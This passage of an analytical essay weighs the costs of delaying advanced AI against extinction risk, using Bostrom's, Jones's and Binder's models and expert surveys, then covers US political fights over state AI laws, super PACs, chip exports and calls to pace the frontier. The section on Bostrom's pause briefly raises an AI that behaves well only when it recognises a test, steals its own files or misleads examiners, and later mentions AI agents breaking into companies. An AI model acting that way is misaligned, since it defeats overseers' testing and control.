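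Faster reasoning would also leave most of the time needed to develop a drug unchanged. The American trade group BIO calculated that drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 spent an average of 10.5 years in human trials and regulatory review, and that about 8 percent of the drugs entering trials reached the market. If AI cut the laboratory work before those trials from five years to one, a new drug would still take more than eleven years. AI could help more by identifying drugs that would fail, but doubling the success rate would produce twice as many drugs without getting any of them to market sooner.

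Governments can shorten trials when they want to. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December. Companies ran the stages of testing close together and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The trial also finished quickly because so many people were catching the virus. Alzheimer's develops too slowly for a trial of a preventive drug to finish that fast.

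Even if slow trials meant that cures always came ten years after advanced AI, delaying AI by a year would still delay the cures by a year, and people would die waiting for them. Which AI is delayed matters more than how long trials take. Insilico did not need a superintelligence to design rentosertib, and governments could slow the most advanced general models while leaving specialized medical tools alone. Some deaths also have causes that intelligence alone will not remove. Malaria and tuberculosis killed nearly two million people in 2023, although doctors already know how to prevent or treat both.

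### A year of deaths against the risk of extinction

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reminds those who want to stop AI. That comes to 62 million a year, out of a world population that the United Nations puts at about 8.2 billion. If advanced AI would prevent some share of those deaths but might also kill everyone, a year's delay saves as many lives as it costs when:

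fall in extinction risk = share of deaths prevented × 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion

The break-even point is about 0.76 percentage points if AI would prevent every death, 0.38 if it would prevent half of them, and 0.08 if it would prevent a tenth. The calculation slightly overstates the harm of delay, because it counts the deaths AI would prevent even if AI kills everyone.

These numbers look small, but whether a delay can achieve them depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with.

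| Extinction risk without a delay | Share of that risk a one-year delay must remove if AI would prevent all deaths | If AI would prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 38% |
| 5% | 15% | 8% |
| 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 25% | 3% | 2% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent can reasonably oppose a year's delay, since the delay would be worthwhile only if a year of research removed three quarters of the danger, and no one expects that. At 25 percent, even slow progress on safety would justify waiting. Andreessen is right that slowing AI leads to deaths, but this is enough to decide whether to slow down only if we also accept his belief that the risk is close to zero.

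Delay can look less harmful when we count years of life lost instead of lives. Most people who die are old. Suppose that curing whatever killed them would have given them ten more years on average, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person now alive. The break-even point then falls from 0.76 points to about 0.19. But if AI could reverse aging, a person of 85 would have as much to gain as a person of 20, and the break-even point would return to about 0.76. The techno-optimist case is therefore much stronger if AI can reverse aging than if it can only treat diseases.

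Counting future generations changes the answer far more. About 132 million babies are born each year. If that continued for only 10,000 years, extinction now would prevent 1.3 trillion lives as well as ending 8.2 billion. A year's delay would then be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.005 percentage points, or about one chance in 21,000. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that this reasoning could justify very long delays.

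Some accelerationists don't accept that possible people should count for so much. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for evaluating AI with the ordinary tools of policy rather than a special framework. Governments do not normally put people who may live in 10,000 years ahead of those who need a hospital today. But most parents would object to a policy that helped them and meant their grandchildren were never born, so ordinary morality also gives some weight to avoiding extinction.

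A better argument for someone who does care about the distant future is that nuclear war or an engineered disease could also end humanity, and a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent both. If the chance of such a disaster is 0.1 percent a year, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least that much. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) is based on this comparison. Binder would wait until another year of safety work reduced the risk from AI by no more than the other dangers added. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that people who valued only their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

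### How much danger wealth is worth

The break-even calculation ignores money, although techno-optimists promise abundance as well as cures. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. His answer depends mostly on how quickly people tire of being richer. He measures a person's well-being in a year as:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

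Here c is consumption, with today's American average set at 1. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū makes being alive worth more than zero. The important number is γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When γ is exactly 1, the formula becomes ū + ln c.

Jones sets ū using the risks Americans take for money, which imply that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. Well-being today is therefore 6. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds another 0.69, without limit. If γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c. The first doubling raises it from 6 to 6.5, the next to 6.75, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. A person whose γ is 2 would be foolish to take a large risk of losing 6 to gain at most 1.

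In Jones's simplest model, each year of running AI makes everyone 10 percent richer and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If γ, which measures risk aversion, is 1, society should run AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the danger is 2 percent a year, society should not start under either assumption. The model values life at six years' consumption, so a 2 percent chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 12 percent of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10 percent gain.

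Jones also calculated the largest one-time risk worth taking when the alternative is never to use AI. In this version, the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and people would live 100 years on average. The table compares 10 percent growth with an immediate jump to infinite wealth, and lifespans of 100 years with lifespans of 200.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and lives twice as long |
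|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For anyone whose γ is 2 or more, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than fast growth does, but longer lives justify a great deal more. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are measured in the same units, since AI would add years of life if it went well and take them away if it went wrong. An extra year of good life also doesn't lose its value the way a third car does. This suggests techno-optimists should talk less about abundance and more about medicine, though their case would then depend on the promised benefits that need the longest trials.

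Jones would also expect poor people to accept more danger than rich people, because they have less to lose and gain more from doubling their income. The investors and company heads who now decide how fast AI develops are among the richest people in the world. By his reasoning, they should be unusually reluctant to accept danger for more money, unless they care more about living longer or expect to gain something that money does not measure.

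When Jones gave future people more weight, the tolerable risk fell in one case and rose in another. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth but no extra years of life, it fell from 7 percent to 3 percent. With longer lives as well, it rose from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation would enjoy them. Counting future people made delay look better in the earlier calculation, but in Jones's model, society must use AI now or never. If it could wait a few decades and still get the longer lives, nearly all future people would have them anyway, and hurrying would mainly add danger.

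Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until AI is safer. Houlden extended Jones's model from *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) to let society pause and improve safety. In August 2025, he corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases in which a pause was worthwhile.

### Bostrom's operation

Bostrom approaches the question of when to launch by comparing humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it, and must weigh the chance of finding a better surgeon against the chance of a heart attack while waiting. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today.

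His starting point is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. A chance x of immediate death for everyone is then worth taking if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching an AI that would extend people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400 raises their life expectancy if the risk that it kills them is below 97 percent. He does not recommend launching at 96 percent, and most of his paper adds considerations that this model leaves out. If AI extended average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Even with 1,400 years, the limit falls to 44 percent for people who value each later year of life 3 percent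 less than the one before.

When waiting makes AI safer, the patient should have the operation once the risk falls below a certain level. In Bostrom's simplest version, without any discount for later years, that level is:

risk at launch = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r)

In this model, how long humanity should wait for superintelligence depends on the death rates before and after it arrives and on how quickly safety work reduces the danger. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about eight months, until the risk is about 19 percent.

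The table shows longer waits, which come from a fuller version of the model in the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That version assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as it is now, that people discount the future by 3 percent a year, and that they are moderately cautious about risking their lives.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
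|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 32 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 90% | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years |

Launching early often makes sense when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. Waiting gains nothing if researchers make no progress, and only a short wait is needed if they remove 90 percent of the danger each year. The longest waits make sense for dangerous systems that become safer only gradually.

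Bostrom's death rate makes these waits too short. He turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5 percent. That would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million that his own daily figure implies. Most people die old, so far fewer of those alive today will die in the next few years than his formula assumes. With the actual rate of 0.76 percent, the risk at which launching becomes the best choice falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Starting from a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait becomes roughly ten years instead of eight months. His basic point holds because people would still die during the wait, but the model supports a much longer delay than he reports.

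He also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks and months. He therefore suggests an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely.

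During that pause, developers would test the system and use the results to decide when to launch. In his example, they begin with no idea how dangerous it is and consider seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 percent equally likely, so their initial estimate is the average, 50 percent. The system's chance of failing each test equals its level of risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk fails 20 percent of the time. Leaving aside any safety work done in between, a single pass would lower the developers' estimate to about 20 percent, and a single failure would raise it to about 80 percent.

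A test this informative would be very valuable, but it works only if dangerous systems can't tell when they are being tested. If a system behaves well only because it recognizes the test, passing is almost no evidence that it is safe. The plan also depends on an unreleased AGI being harmless. A system capable enough to need a pause might steal its own files or mislead the people examining it. Reaching that stage sooner leaves less time to prepare.

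Progress in ordinary medicine weakens the case for hurrying. Bostrom imagines that scientists are about to cut age-related decline by 90 percent without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then mean fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now, and it would make sense to use that time to make AI much safer. He doubts that AI just short of AGI will bring such medical progress quickly, because clinical trials and the worldwide supply of new treatments take time. But techno-optimists who expect specialized AI to cure most diseases within a decade have less reason to rush toward anything more powerful.

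### Who would accept the operation?

A healthy woman of 25 is likely to survive a 20-year wait for safer AI, while her grandfather is likely to die during it. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should hurry more. In response to the objection that seventy years is a full life and the young should come first, he cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would have given up no more than a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

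The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who describes Bostrom as one of the strongest influences on his view of AI, was shocked by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that the paper ignores future generations, though Bostrom built much of his reputation on writing about them. He also doubts that ordinary people would trade a serious risk of extinction for a chance to live a thousand years. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never discusses consent.

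The surgery analogy leaves out consent, which is a serious omission. A patient chooses surgery for herself, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence would risk the lives of 8 billion people who have not agreed. Bostrom could reply that nobody asks the dying whether they consent to a delay. Both policies impose deaths on people who had no say, but only extinction would leave nobody to reverse the decision. That is a good reason to require more agreement for a launch than for a pause.

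In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for speed, then retreat to the technical model when challenged. A defender said the interests of living people were one part of a fuller moral view, like a parliamentary group that argues for its members without expecting to win every vote. That fairly describes what the paper can support. Bostrom says the paper does not by itself favor any particular policy.

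Both models also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of one person in ten. Each individual faces the same odds in either case. Jones admits that many people consider extinction worse, and that doing so would lower the risk they should accept. Someone who values a country, a language or the human species for its own sake has much more to lose from the chance of extinction, because if one person in ten died, the survivors could carry these on.

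Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A government might exempt its military and so push the work into secret programs. Chips might keep improving while training stopped, so developers would leap ahead when the ban ended. The people with the power to end a pause might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. He is less worried about a leading developer that uses part of its lead for extra precautions, since that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

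### The race-to-win calculation

For the race-to-win camp, the main benefit of speed is a lower chance of Chinese dominance, and cures that come sooner are a bonus. This is harder to count than deaths. The people under a foreign dictatorship would still be alive, so the camp has to say how bad that would be compared with extinction. Racing is right if:

fall in the chance of Chinese dominance × how bad it is compared with extinction > rise in extinction risk

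Suppose, using invented numbers, that China has a 40 percent chance of building superintelligence first if America takes its time, and a 10 percent chance if America races. Suppose also that a Chinese system would have a 20 percent chance of escaping control and killing everyone, and that a careful American system would have a 10 percent chance and a hurried one a higher chance. If whoever first builds a controllable superintelligence will dominate the world, racing cuts the chance of Chinese dominance from 32 percent to 8 percent. The argument for racing therefore depends on the real values of these probabilities and on whether the first builder would dominate.

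| Risk from a hurried American system | Effect of racing on total extinction risk | How bad Chinese dominance must be for racing to be right, if extinction is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Falls by 1.2 points | Any amount |
| 15% | Rises by 1.5 points | 6 |
| 20% | Rises by 6 points | 25 |
| 25% | Rises by 10.5 points | 44 |
| 35% | Rises by 19.5 points | 81 |

If hurrying barely affects how careful American developers are, racing makes everyone safer because it keeps a less careful developer from going first. If hurrying doubles the American risk from 10 percent to 20, a person should support racing only if they think Chinese dominance would be at least 25 percent as bad as extinction. Many people would agree that it would be, especially if they expect the dictatorship to last forever and count the generations who would live under it. Fewer would agree that it would be at least 81 percent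 as bad.

The figures in the last column double if the first superintelligence has only an even chance of giving its owner dominance. If the risk from hurrying is 35 percent, racing is then justified only for someone who thinks Chinese rule would be worse than human extinction. The race-to-win case is therefore weakest for people who doubt that AI will be decisive.

The table also leaves out any harm from American dominance. An Indian or a Brazilian might prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance but want neither, and would gain less than an American from an American victory.

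### What experts estimate

Surveys give some idea of which risk estimates are reasonable, although small changes in wording affect the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four versions of a question about the chance of extinction or a similar outcome in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was 5 percent for three versions and 10 percent for the other.

In one version, reproduced on the betting site Manifold, respondents assumed that machines would eventually reach a high level of intelligence and divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Everyone who completed the survey answered this version and one of the others. In a broad version, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The version with the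 median of 10 percent covered only cases in which people could not control advanced AI. This narrower event cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment by AI from any cause. Different people answered the broad and narrow versions, and the wording probably made them think about different things.

Researchers who build AI are also not necessarily good at predicting its effects on the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes both AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that between May and June 2026 the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end.

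| Median expert's estimate of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow up to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid up to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts associate faster progress with much greater danger, but their estimates don't show that slowing AI down would remove all of the difference in danger. A world where AI advances slowly because it turns out to be hard to develop may also be safer for other reasons.

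A catastrophe, as the panel defined it, would kill between a tenth of humanity and all of it. If slower progress did lower the chance of one by 8 percentage points, it would save between 0.8 and 8 percent of the world's population on average. If it also postponed cures by five years, and AI would have prevented every death in that time, 3.8 percent of the population would die because of the delay. The experts' median estimates could therefore support either policy, depending on how deadly they expect the catastrophe to be.

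Most AI researchers may not think about extinction very often. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that when a University College London team asked more than 4,000 of them about their worries, extinction was not the main one. This is consistent with a median estimate of 5 percent, because people can think a disaster unlikely and spend more time worrying about harms they already see. Leaders of AI companies sometimes give higher figures for less clearly defined outcomes. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, which need not mean extinction.

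Suppose the median of 5 percent is right and safety work removes a tenth of the danger each year. A year's delay then lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which justifies waiting if AI would prevent only half of all deaths, but not if it would prevent all of them. If the starting risk is 10 percent, a year's delay lowers it by a full point, which justifies waiting in both cases. To oppose even a one-year delay, techno-optimists therefore have to believe that AI is less dangerous than this, that it would prevent nearly all deaths, or that an extra year of safety work would achieve very little.

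The race-to-win camp needs different evidence, and one of the panel's other forecasts poses a problem for it. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The United States is one of the eight. An American victory is worth less to the camp if the speed that brings it also makes American democracy less likely to last. None of these surveys covered how much more dangerous an American laboratory becomes when it hurries, the figure that matters most to the camp's calculation.

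## Where the two camps act together in American politics and where they split

The two camps disagree about how dangerous AI is, but many in both have fought state AI laws since 2024, because a law that slows American companies would delay the cures techno-optimists hope for and shorten the lead the race-to-win camp wants to keep. Investors and technology companies have paid for much of the campaign against these laws. The camps agree much less about selling chips to China, Chinese models that anyone can download, and whether American companies should slow down.

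### The campaign against state laws

The first big fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. Developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have had to test them for catastrophic dangers before release and keep a way to shut them down. Andreessen's firm, a16z, funded a website, stopsb1047.com, to urge Californians to contact their legislators. According to Transformer, the site included a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". a16z, the best-known techno-optimist firm, was already relying on the race-to-win camp's main argument.

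OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill as well. Musk supported it, and Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei feared China as much as the bill's opponents did, but he also thought the dangers it addressed were real. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. It is hard to tell how much the warnings about China influenced him. A year later he signed a lighter bill, also by Wiener, that makes large developers publish their safety plans.

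In 2025 the campaign moved to Congress, where a single law could override every state. The House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and Cruz championed the provision in the Senate. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would let China surge ahead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

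There is a good argument for one national law. Fifty sets of rules would cost a startup more, relative to its size, than Google, and a model that is dangerous in Ohio is dangerous in Texas too. But that argument supports replacing state laws, and the 2025 ban would have removed them without putting anything in their place. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht calls this "empty" preemption. He sympathizes with the accelerationists but thinks they are harming themselves by arguing that no rules are necessary, because this leaves other people to write the rules that Congress will turn to after a serious accident.

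### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

In August 2025, accelerationists created Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political group that may spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group said it would support candidates who favored a consistent national framework for AI and oppose policies that help China gain superiority in AI, so its program included aims of both camps (Leading the Future, 2025). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the group's funding at $125 million. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that about $100 million of that came from a16z and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It also reports that OpenAI stresses its independence from the group.

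A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic supplied about half of the $80 million that Public First's main group had raised, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred some of its money from being spent on elections. Anthropic, the company most closely associated with the fear of a Chinese lead, was therefore funding the opponents of a group that campaigned on the same fear.

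| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, Amodei |
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

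Most of these figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own total. A tracker run by the writer Molly White found just $79 million of AI super PAC spending, but it covered only House and Senate races. Leading the Future also spent money elsewhere, including more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and was running for Congress, as a warning to others. It was copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had frightened critics by helping to defeat a few of them in 2024. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, saw a problem with this plan, because few Americans own cryptocurrency or care about the rules for it, whereas many were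 already angry about AI. Bores was not close to leading the race when the group attacked him, and the attacks made him better known.

He still lost the primary in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leicht had warned months earlier that a defeat with several possible explanations would not frighten anyone. The victory also cost the group donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, and in October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would give no more.

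After that, both networks largely avoided close races. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. The large exception was the $4.8 million that two groups linked to Leading the Future spent in the final weeks to help Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

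Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races and Public First's won 59 percent, but these rates mostly reflect the seats each network chose. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how such rates can mislead. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White concludes that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races went to losers.

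Accelerationists did worse on policy than one would expect from their win rate. Scott Wiener, whose bill accelerationists had defeated in 2024, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future had supported for governor of Florida, came out in favor of state AI rules. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

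Even so, the elections were not a referendum on accelerationism. Democrats did well nearly everywhere, for many reasons besides AI, and the super PACs' advertisements seldom mentioned AI. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* found that the super PACs promoted candidates to Democratic voters as willing to stand up to Trump and to Republican voters as endorsed by him. Republicans did use the China argument in their campaign, and it seems to have failed. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist quoted in Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, said that "beat China" had not resonated at all in places where the party needed it to.

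After the election, Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass the Senate without 60 votes, which helps anyone who wants no federal rules. But a federal law overriding state AI laws would normally need 60 votes too, so a deadlock in Congress leaves the state laws in force. Accelerationists who want to remove those laws will probably have to offer Congress some federal rules in exchange.

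### What the public wants

In a Gallup poll published in September 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In November 2026, two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

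The Gallup question is better evidence about racing because it includes a tradeoff. But the part Gold quotes does not mention China, and some of the 80 percent might answer differently if a pollster told them that China would take the lead. The question is also about rules, which most people support for almost any product, and not about a pause. The exit poll excludes nonvoters. Even so, the two polls make it hard for either camp to claim public support. Techno-optimists have the larger problem because they need people to believe that AI will do more good than harm, while a race-to-win advocate can agree with the two-thirds and still want America to build it first.

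### Chips for China

Amodei wants tight export controls on chips because he expects powerful AI to be decisive, while people who think AI is safe and useful have little reason to restrict chip sales. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", Transformer reports. Sacks wants America to win in the commercial sense, so he can consistently support selling chips to China. He prefers Chinese AI that runs on American chips to a China that learns to make its own.

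Trump has moved between these positions. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. By August it was allowing the sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. A government that feared a decisive Chinese advantage would be unlikely to bring it closer in return for a quarter of the revenue. Hyams similarly complains that the administration warning of a Chinese threat is also "arming China".

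Sacks's argument works only if continued sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. That looks doubtful, because in August 2025 Chinese officials urged local companies to avoid the H20 even though they could buy it. A government that has decided to replace American chips can use imports to keep its AI companies going until its own factories catch up. Sacks could answer that Huawei will improve more slowly if Nvidia takes some of its customers, which is probably also true.

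The two effects happen at different times. As an invented example, suppose strict controls halve the computing power available to Chinese developers until 2030, but the extra business lets Huawei match Nvidia in 2033 instead of 2038. If the dangerous period for AI is 2027 to 2030, the controls help America when it matters most. If that period begins in 2034, the controls will have given China a strong chip industry by then. Amodei expects powerful AI within a year or two, so he should want the controls even if Sacks is right about Huawei. People who doubt AGI is close have more reason to worry about creating a competitor.

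### Chinese models that anyone can download

Open-weight models cause a different disagreement, because the Chinese developer is giving something to America instead of buying from it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Andreessen called it "a profound gift to the world". Two days later he called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. He evidently reacted both as a techno-optimist, who can welcome a free and capable model whoever made it, and as someone who wants America to win, who can be alarmed that a Chinese company made it.

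Others drew the conclusions they already favored. Sacks said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Amodei thought R1 made chip controls more important. He also said DeepSeek's model was worse than almost any other Anthropic had tested at refusing to give dangerous information about biological weapons.

The argument revived in July 2026 after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, its cheap and capable open-weight model. On techno-optimist premises, Americans have no reason to object, because American startups get a cheap tool and competition forces American companies to lower their prices. Andreessen had argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that governments should put no barriers in the way of open-source AI.

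How much the race-to-win camp should worry about Chinese open-weight models depends on what its members fear. Those who fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage should care mostly about the strongest models and the chips behind them, since a slightly weaker model that China gives away would not provide one. Those who want the world to run on American technology should be far more worried, because a company in Brazil or Indonesia that builds its products on Kimi K3 may never buy an American model. Those who fear misuse have reason to object to any very capable open-weight model, because terrorists can download it and nobody can recall it.

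These fears lead to conflicting policies. Washington could forbid American companies to use Chinese models. That would protect them against hidden flaws, which is a sensible precaution in government systems, but it would not affect criminals or users in other countries. Washington could instead encourage American companies to release open-weight models, as the *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 recommends. That would help America keep foreign customers, but Chinese developers could also download the models. Techno-optimists would welcome the second policy, while someone who thinks AI may be as dangerous as nuclear weapons would find it strange to pursue a lead over China by publishing the technology.

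### Pacing

The largest dispute began on September 12, 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into several companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he asked companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and democratic governments to coordinate their safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms* notes that by pacing he did not mean halting model training.

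Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and that Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Both promises concern inspection, which is a much smaller concession for a company than holding back a product.

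Altman and Musk have made some of the grandest predictions of abundance, so people can hope for a great deal from AI and still want to slow it down. A techno-optimist who thinks there is a real chance of disaster should accept a short delay to protect the benefits. Andreessen opposes any delay more because he believes the danger is imaginary than because of his hopes for medicine.

The race-to-win camp's premises also allow a slowdown, as long as it is shorter than America's lead over China. Anyone in that camp who rejects one has to say either that the danger is small or that a slowdown would use up the lead. Trump said both. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that two days after the essay appeared, Trump told journalists at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins. In a phone call with Jensen Huang that was broadcast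 live at a conference, he called the fears "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world.

Speaker Johnson's argument against an AI moratorium relied entirely on competition with China. *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us". But Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. Johnson also proposed that the heads of the companies meet with Congress to find the right balance, which is closer to Amodei's position than his rejection of a moratorium suggests. Treasury Secretary Bessent had already said that the real threat to AI safety was another country setting the global standard. On that view, an American slowdown is itself a safety risk, though Bessent would still have to explain why being American would make a standard safe.

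Sacks replied more sharply that if Anthropic's unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, it should do so and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is partly fair, since no law forces a company to release a dangerous model. But a company that waits alone may lose its customers to one that does not, and if the other company's model is just as dangerous, the public is no safer. Competitors who agree to slow down together may also be breaking antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from agreeing to restrict supply, so they might need the government's permission.

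On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord gives Amodei some of the outside scrutiny he wanted and doesn't change Trump's position on speed, which is probably why both men could sign. Huang also signed, although he thinks people exaggerate the dangers. The accord doesn't oblige anybody to slow down, even if an auditor finds that a company has ignored its own safety rules.

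### A "decel" president?

Accelerationists call people who want to slow technology "decels". 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applies the word to Trump and blames effective accelerationists for bringing a decel president on themselves. The label is odd, since Trump has refused every request for a slowdown.

Several federal actions could earn Trump the label. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. His tariffs on metals have made data centers more expensive to build. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump claimed in September that his administration had already stopped AI companies from doing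 things it considered harmful, and that it had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them.

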